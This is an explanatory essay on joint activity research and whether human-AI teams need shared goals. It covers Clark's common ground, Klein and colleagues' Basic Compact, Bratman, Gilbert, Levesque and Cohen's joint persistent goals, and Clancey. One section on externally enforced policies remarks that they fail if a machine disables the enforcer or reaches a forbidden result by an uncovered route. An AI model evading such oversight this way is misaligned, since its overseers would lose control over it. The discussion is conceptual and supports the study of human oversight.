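# Joint activity research and whether human-AI teams need shared goals

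## What joint activity research studies

Joint activity research studies how people coordinate when each person's actions depend on what the others do, and what a machine must be able to do to take part. It draws on the psychology of conversation and on a branch of engineering that developed around control rooms and cockpits. Its examples include waltzing, driving in traffic, surgery and air traffic control. Since the early 2000s, its main practical aim has been to make automation what the field calls a "team player".

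### People and machines as one system

Cognitive systems engineering is a branch of engineering that treats people and their machines as a single system and studies how well that system does its job. It took shape in the early 1980s, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators were confused about what was happening inside the plant. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. Operators work from a mental model of the machine. The machine's design also embodies a model of the operator, which the designer has to fit to the people who will operate the machine.

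Joint activity research measures how well a person and a machine perform together. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods considered an imaginary expert program of the kind that AI developers were then building. The user types in the data, the program returns a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its developers would judge the program by how often its solutions are correct, but Woods wanted to judge the user and program as a pair. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or override the solution. Woods saw a danger that people in that position either routinely reject the program's output or stop making the decision themselves. When the user and program work together this poorly, the pair may do worse than the program alone.

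### From conversation to teamwork

The engineers later adopted an account of coordination from Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) argues that using language is a form of joint action, which people carry out by acting in coordination. Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers would not be waltzing if they danced the same steps in separate rooms, even if each danced perfectly.

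Conversation has the same structure. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", and she answers no only after he says "yeah". Although he had finished his sentence, he had not yet managed to ask her anything, because she had shown that she did not understand him. Clark and Brennan call the work of establishing that one has been understood "grounding". It requires only that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

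Grounding adds to the parties' common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and keep checking and repairing as they work. "Share" needs some care. If two people each happen to know that a meeting starts at eight, neither can yet rely on the other to turn up; each must also be able to count on the other's knowing. A common way to spell this out is as an endless ladder: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on upwards. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common Ground*, rejects the ladder as a description of anything in people's heads. For *k* people the *n*th rung alone contains *k*ⁿ separate statements, so that two people need 16 at the fourth rung and three people need 81. He prefers a definition that he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, which rests on some public basis *b*, such as a spoken agreement or a scene that everyone is looking at. A proposition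 *p* is common ground in a group if and only if:

- every member has information that *b* holds;
- *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
- *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

A father and son looking together at a shell on a beach meet these conditions for the proposition that there is a shell between them. They can still be wrong about what else they share. The father may assume they both think it's a snail shell while the son assumes they both think it's a conch, and neither finds out until one of them mentions it. People can act only on their own beliefs about what is shared, and teams get into trouble when those beliefs diverge.

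Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods applied Clark's account to teamwork in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a chapter that circulated in 2004 and was published in 2005. They thought conversation was a good but partial model, because it involves little planning, leadership or split-second timing. They therefore looked at relay races, at highway traffic, where strangers coordinate without ever meeting, and at high school football coaching, where people take directives. The chapter is a conceptual analysis supported by worked examples and incidents from earlier studies. This kind of analysis can show that a set of concepts fits many different cases, but not how much each concept contributes to performance.

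### What makes work joint, and what it requires

Klein and colleagues call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have worked in parallel, because neither's work depended on the other's. Two shoppers reaching for the last loaf on the shelf affect each other but don't intend to produce anything together. The intention need not come from goodwill. People join because they lack a skill, want to get the job done faster, like the company, or were told to by their boss.

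Parties to a joint activity need interpredictability, which means that each can predict the others' actions well enough to coordinate. In a relay race, the waiting runner has to start accelerating before the baton arrives so that both runners are near full speed when they make the handoff within a short stretch of track. To do this, each needs a good idea of where the other will be a moment later. A coach who tried to call the exact instant from the side would add confusion. Shared routines help, partly because they make silence informative. If a colleague would normally call out on seeing a fault but hasn't, there is probably no fault in view.

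Team members rely largely on common ground to predict each other's actions, and it also lets them communicate in fewer words. In a relay race, for example, the incoming runner says "stick" as he nears his teammate. Klein and colleagues write out the full message that this word replaces, which is more than thirty words long and would take too much breath to say while sprinting.

Their other main example comes from an operating theatre. Two anaesthetists were looking after a patient during surgery on a cerebral aneurysm, a weak, bulging artery in the brain. During a quiet phase, the senior anaesthetist left to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then fell. The junior anaesthetist, a resident, treated the fall and paged his colleague, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to race. When the senior anaesthetist returned, he glanced at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic",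 meaning that the heart was beating fast. The resident replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", or slow. An outsider would not understand the exchange, but the senior anaesthetist learned from it that his first impression was wrong. The original problem had been a slow heart rate, which is worse than a fast one in this operation, and the two could now look for its cause.

People lose this sort of common ground unless they maintain it. Klein once arranged for a colleague to repeat one of his talks in Vienna, and asked an assistant to send over "the presentation". She sent the slides, but he had also meant a separate file of exercise handouts. The colleague didn't ask for the handouts because he didn't know they existed, and Klein took his silence to mean that everything had arrived. Klein discovered the gap by chance the day before the flight. Klein and colleagues regard this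 as the basic pattern of breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something, and the other doesn't ask about it because they don't know it, which reinforces the belief.

The parties also need directability, the ability to change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. The term comes from *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), which pairs it with observability: users need to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need to step in. People redirect each other all the time, often without words, as dancers do with a change of pressure.

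### The Basic Compact and its costs

All of this requires the parties to be willing to put in effort. Klein and colleagues call that willingness the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part in a joint activity, support the coordination it needs, and say so before leaving. The Compact includes some commitment about goals, though its extent is disputed. Klein and colleagues doubted that any machine of their time could fully enter into it. The parties renew the Compact during the activity by acknowledging signals, taking their turns and repairing misunderstandings.

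The chapter illustrates it with a convoy, an example from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his house, so he can follow her. If they have agreed on this, Alice will drive more slowly and avoid clever shortcuts. If a third person arranged the convoy and neither driver is sure what the other has accepted, small events become hard to interpret. Bob sees Alice turning down side streets, decides that she is lost, and goes off on his own, and Alice circles back to look for him.

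Bob's behavior there is an unsignalled withdrawal, which means he abandons a joint activity while the other party still believes that the Basic Compact holds. The Compact allows people to leave, and they often have good reason to. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn everyone nearby not to expect normal driving. Leaving without a signal does damage because the others go on planning around a partner who is no longer taking part. How soon they notice depends on how closely the participants' actions depend on one another. A relay runner's failure to take the baton is obvious at once, but noticing a withdrawal on a highway can take longer because drivers who are keeping the Compact show no obvious sign of it.

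In the 2006 chapter *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Clark explains why it is so harmful for one partner to quit a joint activity without the other. Someone who privately decides to have coffee at noon can drop the idea without affecting anyone else. When two people agree to meet for coffee, each commits to taking part on condition that the other does, so if one fails to appear, the other can't do their part either. Clark compares them to two porters carrying a passenger in a sedan chair, who can only set it down together.

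Keeping all this up takes time and effort beyond the task itself, for signalling, waiting, monitoring and repair. The field calls this coordination cost. Klein and colleagues list time lost waiting for someone else to finish, effort spent on handoffs, work wasted because not everyone has heard about a change of direction, and the extra difficulty of diagnosing a fault when many parts are moving. Splitting a 400-metre race among four runners can make it faster, but splitting it among twenty-four would not, even with fresher runners, because every handoff loses time. Signalling too little saves effort for a while but makes a breakdown more likely. Building common ground takes effort early and saves it later, so good teams do much of it before the critical period begins.

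### Four meanings of "shared goals"

Writers on teamwork often say that partners need shared goals, but they use the phrase to mean at least four different things. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, a short companion to the chapter, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe the Basic Compact as an agreement to work toward "shared goals". Three sentences later, they allow that these goals may be individual ones, such as each driver's wish to get home safely.

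A *common goal* is an outcome that all the parties want and know they all want, such as winning for a relay team. *Compatible goals* are different goals that the same coordinated activity can serve. A *bare commitment to coordinate* is the Basic Compact with as little agreement about ends as possible. Klein and colleagues remark that even two people in a furious argument keep to a Compact as long as they want the argument to continue. *Value alignment*, a term from AI safety, means that an AI system has aims and priorities that people would endorse across situations, including ones nobody foresaw. *Goal alignment* differs from all of these because it is the degree to which the parties' goals favour the same actions within a single task.

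The convoy example shows that compatible goals, a common goal, a commitment to coordinate and shared values are different things. Alice wants to reach her destination and Bob wants to reach his house. Their goals are compatible and they have a commitment to coordinate, but they have no common goal unless one counts the convoy itself. If Bob follows Alice without telling her, their goals are still compatible, but the commitment is gone. If they were instead taking spare keys to the same stranded friend by separate routes, they would have a common goal but no joint activity. Values vary independently of all these. Alice could be someone who would drive away from an accident she had caused, and still lead Bob home without trouble if no accident happens. She could also share all his values and lose him at the second traffic light because nobody told her he was following.

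People can keep doing their part in a joint activity while objecting to what they believe it is doing to someone else, as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s showed. Volunteers believed that they were teaching another man a list of word pairs and giving him a stronger electric shock for every mistake. The other man was working with Milgram. In one version, 62 percent of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling or protesting. Clark reads this as the effect of accumulated joint commitments. A volunteer had agreed to join the study, then to play the teacher, then to each word pair in turn, and he had to break all of these commitments alone to refuse the next shock. The evidence for this reading is suggestive. An analysis of transcripts by Andre Modigliani and François Rochat found that people who objected early were more likely to stop early.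 When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, 20 percent went to the maximum, against 65 percent in the standard version. Clark supposes that the telephone left less room for negotiation, but it also took the experimenter out of the room, so the comparison cannot separate his explanation from Milgram's own, which was obedience to authority.

Distinguishing these senses leaves two questions open. The first is how much a person and a machine must agree on goals to work well together, and whether compatible goals or a commitment alone is enough when they have no common goal. Researchers can study this by varying the partners' goals and measuring how well they do. The second is whether good teamwork can replace value alignment. A machine might be predictable, maintain common ground, accept redirection and give notice before it drops out, and still have aims that people would reject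 if they saw it act on them elsewhere. Measurements of teamwork are at best indirect evidence on this second question, because value alignment also covers situations that no experimenter thought to include.

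## How much agreement on goals the theories require

Definitions of coordination and teamwork differ on whether the parties need a common goal. Klein and colleagues argue that people often coordinate without one, while psychologists who study military teams include a common goal in their definition of a team. Philosophers and computer scientists take positions in between and specify more exactly what the parties must want, believe and tell each other.

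### Coordination without a common goal

Before giving their own account, Klein and colleagues considered three earlier definitions of coordination and found them all too narrow. They objected that one, "managing dependencies between activities", leaves out how people resolve conflicts between their goals. Another describes team members timing their actions to fit together so that they accomplish their goal. In the third, Klein's own from 2001, several parties act in concert to achieve a common goal by following a script they all understand. The last two definitions don't fit highway driving, because drivers have almost no goal in common, except perhaps protecting themselves, and no script beyond the rules and customs of the road.

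Each driver has a reason to want the coordination to work and has to give something up for it. Klein and colleagues include this in the Basic Compact as a commitment to "some degree of goal alignment", which means that one or more parties relax a short-term goal so that the activity can serve longer-term ones. A driver in a hurry who brakes to let another car merge gives up a few seconds for a safe journey, and people in an angry argument each have to stop talking now and then.

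The parties also need to know something about each other's goals, which is different from having the same ones. Klein and colleagues count the participants' goals, and how committed each participant is to the activity's success, among the most important parts of common ground.

People who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. The chapter describes a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and rerouted the aircraft, with the agreement of the captain and air traffic control. A second control centre then took over the flight, rejected the new route and returned the aircraft to the old one. The captain complied because he assumed the centre knew about the storms. The weather trapped the aircraft, which circled until it began to run low on fuel and then flew through the storms to land. Presumably everyone involved wanted a safe flight, but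 they failed to coordinate because neither the captain nor the controller checked what the other knew.

In Klein and colleagues' account, the Compact can be stronger or weaker. International peacekeeping missions, for example, may find the Compact hard to maintain, and some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions. This suggests that the agreement a group needs depends on how complicated its joint work is.

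The highway is an awkward example for Klein and colleagues, though. They define joint activity as requiring an intention to work together, which most drivers lack. They say that drivers have a Basic Compact to follow the rules, but this stretches "working together" to cover people who mainly want to stay out of each other's way. A definition of coordination might have settled whether highway driving counts. They promise one for the end of the chapter, but the summary of the 2004 draft doesn't contain it.

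### One activity, different reasons

The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman required more than this in his 1992 paper on what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features: the parties respond to each other's actions and intentions, they are committed to the joint activity, and they are committed to supporting each other in it. The last commitment can be quite small, since Bratman required only a willingness to help in at least some circumstances where the partner needs it.

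In a paper of 1993, Bratman gave conditions for two people to share an intention to do something, which he called J:

- I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
- Each of us intends that we J because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
- All of this is common knowledge between us.

Subplans are each person's more detailed plans for carrying out the activity, and they mesh if both people can carry theirs out together. The philosophical paper *Cooperation* considers a version of Bratman's house-painting example in which you and I intend to paint our house and I deliberately buy a colour that you said you did not want. If I could have bought another colour at a similar price, and you know it, I may undermine your share in the intention. We both still want a painted house, but we can't carry out both our plans for painting it.

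People's subplans can mesh even if their reasons differ. I might want to paint the house to make it look smarter, while you want to sell it. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that people who each act on private reasons lack the group reason that full joint action needs. Bratman gives shared intention a more practical role. It coordinates people's actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining, which they would not need if they had to agree on everything before they started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Bratman's condition does not explicitly require the subplans to mesh, only that each party intends them to. Two people can therefore share the intention to paint the house before they have chosen a colour.

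Bratman himself made a further qualification for competitive games. Two people playing chess share an activity and need plans that fit together on when to meet, whose turn it is and how the pieces move. But their plans for the game itself do not mesh, because each intends to win.

Bratman would not count drivers on the highway as acting together. Bratman (2008) argues that two strangers walking side by side are not going for a walk together, even if they adjust to each other to avoid collisions and both know it. He does not think an obligation is needed to make the walk a shared one, because two people can sing a duet together after telling each other that neither is obliged to continue.

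Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, disagrees with Bratman. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that people who share an intention are jointly committed, which gives each of them obligations to the others. Normally, no one can cancel the commitment without the others' agreement. She also argues that a group can share an intention even when its members have no matching personal intentions. Her theory therefore requires less than Bratman's about what each person wants, though it requires more about what they owe each other.

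Bratman's examples are small groups in which no one has authority over the others, so applying his theory to a person who supervises a machine takes an extra argument. Hoffman has a more basic doubt about whether I can intend someone else's actions, as "I intend that we paint" seems to imply, though he allows that this may be a difference in phrasing. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, objects that theories based on duets and house painting cannot explain ventures such as Wikipedia or open-source software. In projects of that size, some people contribute without being committed to the success of the whole.

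### A joint commitment to an outcome

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, who devised the convoy example, wanted to explain why groups hold together when something goes wrong. In *Teamwork* (1991), they say that ordinary traffic involves no teamwork, although drivers coordinate through signs and rules. A convoy, they say, acts more like a single agent with its own goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had already formally defined what distinguishes a convoy from traffic in *On Acting Together* (1990).

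They began with a simpler arrangement. Alice intends to lead Bob until he knows his way, Bob intends to follow, and both know that each will do their part as long as the other does. If Alice realises that she doesn't know where Bob lives, she has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. If Bob recognises a street, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the possibility causes problems. If Bob stops because of engine trouble, Alice may conclude that he knows his way and drive on. Bob can foresee this, so he may be reluctant to stop even though Alice would in fact have waited.

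Treating the pair as one agent does not solve the problem. The pair would then want the outcome until Alice and Bob mutually believed that they had achieved it or never could. But if Alice privately learns that the outcome is impossible, she can no longer want it. The mutual goal then ends without Bob knowing, and before the two have the mutual belief that would release them.

Levesque and colleagues therefore weakened what each party can assume about the other. Let *p* be the outcome and *q* a background reason for pursuing it. Write ◇*p* for "*p* will be true at some point" and □¬*p* for "*p* will never be true". Alice and Bob have a *joint persistent goal* to achieve *p*, relative to *q*, if:

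1. They mutually believe ¬*p*, that is, that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want ◇*p*.
3. Until they mutually believe *p*, □¬*p* or ¬*q*, they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak goal.

Alice holds *p* as a *weak goal* if one of these is true of her:

- She does not believe *p*, and she wants ◇*p*.
- She believes *p*, and she wants this to become a mutual belief.
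- She believes □¬*p*, and she wants this to become a mutual belief.

Bob's weak goal has the same form. In the convoy, *p* is the completion of a loop in which Alice leads and Bob follows as long as Bob doesn't know his way. When Bob recognises his street, he believes that *p* is true, and the joint persistent goal lapses. He remains committed to letting Alice know until they both believe that the convoy is over. Levesque and colleagues prove this from the definition, assuming that Bob does not change his mind about having arrived and can always get the message through. They think the same structure explains why contracts usually specify something to deliver, since a party has to be able to show the other that the work is done.

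The definition requires a lot of mutual belief. If Bob suspects that Alice isn't serious, or believes that she suspects him, they have no joint commitment, even if Alice thinks they do. Levesque and colleagues accept this consequence and apply it to treaties between suspicious states. Klein and colleagues require only that the parties be reasonably confident in each other.

Tambe took up the definition in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) after a series of failures among simulated military helicopters. He had given the software pilots coordination plans written for particular situations. In one run, the company's commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not tell the others, who planned an unnecessary detour around it. A weak goal would have required both pilots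 to inform the others. These failures show that a group easily loses coordination when its members have no general commitment to keeping each other informed. But the pilots also had no explicit representation of which tasks were team tasks or who was taking part in them, so the failures do not show that a joint goal is the only remedy.

Tambe notes that team members who agree on a goal could still pursue it by different routes and cancel out each other's progress. He takes part of his answer from SharedPlans, a theory by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus. The theory requires the group to agree on a recipe, which is a set of steps for doing the task, and to fill in missing steps as it goes. Members who aren't involved in a step need to believe that the members carrying it out have a way to do it, but they don't need to know the details.

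### The common goal in the definition of a team

In 1992, the organisational psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues defined a team as a group whose members depend on one another in working toward a common goal. A 1995 review by Salas and two colleagues also included common goals in its definition, along with assigned roles and interdependence. Both definitions appear in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on research needs for military teams that include AI.

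The committee did not use a single definition of a team throughout. It also cites a definition of a human-AI team as people and AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, which does not mention a common goal. When it argues that a person and an AI system can meet "the definition of a team", it refers to interdependent capabilities, contributions and roles in a task too complex for one agent. It defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", a definition Klein and colleagues had rejected because it leaves out conflicts between goals.

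In the committee's examples, whether a group counts as a team depends mostly on interdependence. A soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either, even though they may all want the same result.

The committee also rejects the idea that every member of a military team must be human. One of its examples is the response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where people worked with search dogs and drones. A search dog presumably wants a reward from its handler and has no concept of disaster response. If the dog is a team member, "common goal" has to mean something closer to the outcome that the team's combined work serves, not an outcome that every member wants and knows the others want.

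In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) note that four decades of research have mostly explained acting together by special shared states in the agents' minds. They define a "collective goal" without relying on such states. A machine could meet this kind of common-goal requirement much more easily than the one in Levesque and colleagues' definition.

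### The convoy under each theory

The table applies each account to Alice and Bob. In the last column, Alice still knows the way but decides halfway that she would rather go somewhere else.

| Account | What each driver must want | What each must tell the other | If Alice changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Their own destination, and to adapt their driving enough to keep the convoy going | That they accept the convoy, what the other needs to know to stay in it, and that they are leaving | She may leave after signalling to Bob |
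| Bratman | That they drive in convoy, with plans that mesh; their reasons may differ | Enough to make their intentions common knowledge and adjust to each other | The shared intention ends; any duty to warn Bob has another source, such as a promise |
| Gilbert | Nothing in particular, if they are jointly committed | That they are ready to commit | She normally needs Bob's agreement |
| Levesque and colleagues | That the convoy continues until Bob knows his way | That Bob knows his way, or that the convoy cannot succeed | She is released only under a condition built into the commitment |
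| Salas and colleagues | A common goal, such as getting Bob home | Not specified | They are no longer a team |

If Alice drives off without wanting Bob to know, she no longer holds the convoy as a weak goal in any of the three ways, so the third condition of the formal definition fails. Because that condition covers the whole period from the start until the two agree that the convoy is over, Alice and Bob never had a joint persistent goal. Levesque and colleagues reason in the same way when they reject their own earlier version. One would normally say that Alice broke a commitment, but the definition covers only commitments that last, so it implies that Bob was wrong to think there was one.

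Alice and Bob could use the background reason *q* to allow for a change of mind, for instance by committing to the convoy for as long as both are willing. Levesque and colleagues suggest similar conditions, such as an expiry date or the absence of an unresolvable disagreement. Once both drivers believe that the condition has failed, the commitment ends, whether or not Bob knows his way. But the 1990 definition of a weak goal doesn't include a private belief that *q* has failed, so it doesn't commit Alice to reporting one. Tambe's version adds this case, requiring anyone who privately finds that the goal has become irrelevant to make this known to the team. With that addition and a suitable *q*, Alice is in much the same position as under the Basic Compact, in which she may leave but has to say so.

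### What a machine must accept

Klein and colleagues demand more of machines than of people, and do not explain why. They reject definitions that require people to have a common goal, but later in the same chapter they write that a software agent must "understand and accept the joint goals of the enterprise", as well as its own role.

It may come from a change of examples. No one sets a purpose for highway traffic or most conversations. The chapter's discussion of machines is largely about cockpits, command posts and mission control, where an organisation has chosen the goal before it introduces the machine. People in those jobs also have to accept the organisation's goal, as a relay runner has to accept the team's. On this reading, the requirement depends on the kind of work and applies to both people and machines.

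There may also be a reason to treat machines differently. Drivers keep to the Compact because they want to arrive safely. Software has no journey of its own, so its designers have to give it a reason to coordinate, and the obvious one is the goal of the joint work. Even so, it might be enough to design the software to do its part and support the coordination, without giving it the goal of the whole enterprise.

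"Accept" may also mean less than "want". Klein and colleagues require agents to take part in goal negotiation, especially when the situation changes. An agent has to tell its operators its current and potential goals and let them redirect it. Such negotiation would be pointless if the agent's goals always matched the operators'. An agent that starts with a different goal, discloses it and gives way when asked would meet this requirement. On this reading, accepting the joint goals is close to directability and does not conflict with what the chapter says about people.

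Understanding a goal is a separate problem from agreeing on it. Klein and colleagues describe a traveller who looks up directions online. The service can find the fastest route, the shortest route or one that avoids highways, but the traveller wants the least confusing route. To find it, the service would have to know which parts of the area the traveller already knows and which landmarks they would recognise. The service cannot represent the traveller's goal, though nothing in the example suggests that it has a conflicting one.

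### Words and facts

Some of the disagreement is about words. Klein and colleagues describe highway traffic much as Cohen and Levesque do. In both accounts, drivers coordinate through signals and rules but are not trying to reach the same place. Cohen and Levesque conclude that traffic is not teamwork, while Klein and colleagues conclude that coordination does not need a common goal. Both can be right, because "teamwork" is a narrower term than "coordination".

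The word "goal" raises a similar problem. Klein and colleagues allow that the parties' only common goal may be to work cooperatively. In Levesque and colleagues' convoy example, the common goal is to complete the convoy. Bratman requires both parties to intend the activity. None of these theories requires Alice and Bob to agree on anything beyond the drive, such as why it is worth making. Salas and colleagues' wording could require more, depending on how broadly one describes the team's goal.

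The theories also try to explain different things. Butterfill (2025) points out that some theorists of shared intention study the meaning of sentences about acting together. Gilbert studies the structure of our thought about acting together, and Bratman studies what underlies the acting itself. So even if a convoy fits Gilbert's account of how people think about commitments, that doesn't show that those commitments keep the cars together.

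It remains an empirical question whether commitment to a joint outcome makes coordination hold up better than separate goals and a duty to signal. People can coordinate without shared goals. *Intentions in Equilibrium*, an AI research paper, formally models agents that choose their intentions based on what others intend. But intentions that suit everyone now may stop suiting someone when conditions change.

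Suppose Bob gets a flat tyre. If Alice is committed to completing the convoy, she has a reason to stop and help him, or at least to wait and then lead him again. Bratman's condition of mutual support also commits her to helping in some such cases. If she is committed only to reaching her own destination and to the Basic Compact, she owes Bob coordination and a clear signal if she leaves, but it is less clear that she owes him help with the tyre.

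A closed road would test the difference more directly. Suppose that the best detour for Alice leads away from Bob's house. Their goals were compatible when they set out but now conflict. Under the Compact, Alice can take the detour as long as she tells Bob that she is leaving, even though this leaves him lost. If both are committed to driving in convoy until Bob knows his way, she has a reason to take the longer road. An experiment on whether a common goal matters therefore has to include something like the closed road, because both pairs of drivers would behave the same way on an open one.

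## Whether a machine can commit to working with people

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could fully enter the kind of Basic Compact that people make with each other, though with some effort they could imagine a machine taking part as a young child does. Their reasons were mostly about what machines could understand, and language models have since weakened several of those reasons. Others doubted that a machine has any purposes of its own to bring to joint work, a claim that is much harder to test.

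### The coordinative asymmetry

Klein and colleagues called the gap between people and machines a "basic coordinative asymmetry". They expected machines to take language and events too literally, miss important parts of an interaction, anticipate poorly and overlook nuance. The person has to make up for all of this. They compared working with such a machine to washing the dishes with a five-year-old. The adult does less washing but has to watch the child, which may be just as much work.

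Nothing in that list concerns what the machine wants. The child may want clean dishes as much as the adult does.

Making a machine more capable does not necessarily make it better at working with people. Klein and colleagues noted that a machine becomes harder to predict as it adapts to its operator, and that operators may then hold back from adapting to the machine. People often predict a colleague by imagining what they would do in the colleague's place, but this usually fails with machines. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, complained that most research on autonomy still aimed at machines that could work alone. They argued that in fast-moving work, few things are more troublesome than a colleague who can do every task alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They also reproduced a list, based on Woods's findings, of what machines need people to do: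 keep the machine's work relevant to its context, keep it stable as conditions change, and correct the machine's model of the world.

### Clancey's personal projects

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, thought "collaboration" was the wrong word for anything a machine could do. In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), he drew on video of scientists working at Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic in July 1999. A biologist looking for organisms that live inside rocks and a geologist studying the crater walked along a ridge together for about forty minutes, breaking rocks open. The geologist identified rocks and carried samples for the biologist, who kept checking that he had enough bags left for his own work. When they found a rock they both wanted, the geologist kept it and the biologist settled for a photograph.

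The same biologist had also sampled a lake from a boat, with a companion who held the boat steady, helped to store the samples and pointed out material worth collecting. Although the companion was highly educated and entirely cooperative, Clancey calls him an assistant rather than a collaborator because he had no project of his own at the lake. Clancey uses "project" to mean something that people pursue as part of who they are and who they want to be. Collaborators each have a project and can see that the other does too, which is why they negotiate. He argues that a machine without a sense of self can't have a personal project, and so can't have a joint one.

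This nearly reverses the requirement in Salas's definition of a team. Clancey's collaborators need separate interests, and the two scientists on the ridge had no research goal in common. Clancey would call a machine that simply adopted its user's goals an assistant, however well it worked. He also asked why anyone would want to build a machine that could decide to withdraw from a project.

The recordings are good evidence about people, but they include no machine, and Clancey's claim that a project requires consciousness is philosophical. He also sets a very high standard for collaboration, which excludes patients working with their doctors and most laboratory assistants. He describes drivers in a convoy as coordinating, or perhaps cooperating, but not collaborating. The man in the boat fell short of this standard but could still have kept the Basic Compact. So even if Clancey is right about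 collaboration, machines might be able to keep the Compact.

Klein and colleagues were sympathetic to Clancey but kept using the terms "teamwork" and "collaboration" because they thought these ideas could help designers build automation that surprises its users less. They did not want to copy human teamwork in every detail, which they compared to insisting that aircraft flap their wings.

### The ten challenges

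The 2004 article *Ten Challenges* breaks the problem into separate demands on a machine. Few of them require agreement about goals.

| Subject | Challenges | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting goals | Basic Compact (1) | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal if it is unable or unwilling to take part fully |
| Revealing goals | Status and intentions (5) | Make its targets, capacities, intentions and next actions obvious |
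| Changing goals and plans | Directability (4), goal negotiation (7), collaborative planning (8) | Let people redirect it, take part in negotiation when the situation changes, and treat plans as tentative |
| Prediction | Adequate models (2), predictability (3), interpreting signals (6) | Model what its partners intend and where they are having trouble, read their signals, and act predictably |
| Attention and cost | Attention management (9), cost control (10) | Point people to what matters without flooding them, and keep down the effort of coordinating |

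Of the ten challenges, only the Basic Compact requires the machine to take on someone else's goal. The other nine do not require agreement on goals, although a machine has to know what its partners are trying to do before it can tell what deserves their attention.

In one of the article's examples, automation compensates invisibly for ice on an aircraft's wing until it nears the limit of its authority, so the crew may take over late and unprepared. The automation was pursuing the right goal, but the crew needed a warning. An alarm set at a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late. To time the warning better, the machine would have to detect that it is struggling before it fails and judge when the crew needs to know.

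### Rules that bind from outside

Klein and colleagues also described a way to direct a machine without relying on its cooperation. People write policies that limit what the machine may do, and something outside the machine enforces them. People can set tighter limits where they trust the machine's competence less, and can change the limits without rewriting its code. Because enforcement is external, the policies bind malicious and faulty machines as firmly as benevolent and well-designed ones.

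This is odd in a theory based on willing agreement, because a policy does not require the machine to be willing.

Policy enforcement works only if the enforcer can detect a forbidden action in time to stop it, and if the machine can't disable the enforcer or reach the same result by a route the rules don't cover. The people who write the policies have to judge the machine's competence correctly and foresee which actions will matter. They also need good intentions, since the same mechanism would hold a well-behaved machine to harmful rules. Klein and colleagues saw part of this problem. Some researchers wanted software to adjust the policies automatically as circumstances changed, and Klein's group warned in a footnote to the chapter that the component making the adjustments would have limits to its own competence.

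Policies are also better at preventing a machine's actions than at getting it to help. A rule can stop a machine from deleting files or make it send a report every hour. It's much harder to write a rule that makes the machine tell its partner whatever the partner would want to know, because that depends on their common ground. External enforcement can therefore limit the damage from a machine that breaks the Compact, but it can't produce the cooperation the Compact is meant to secure.

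### Tool or teammate

The dispute over whether to treat machines as partners is older than joint activity research. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the machine was a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted systems that extended the human intellect and stayed under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, Engelbart's most vocal successor, doubts that designers can deliver a perfect teammate and worries that promising one will mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people remain in control.

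Others object that the word "teammate" plays down what only people contribute, such as responsibility and creativity, a view that *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) associates with classical human factors research. Supporters of the tool metaphor point out that nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer. In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington calls AI an "inhuman partner" and argues that only its answers matter. That is doubtful even for a tool, because Woods's imaginary expert program could have given excellent answers and still worked badly with its user.

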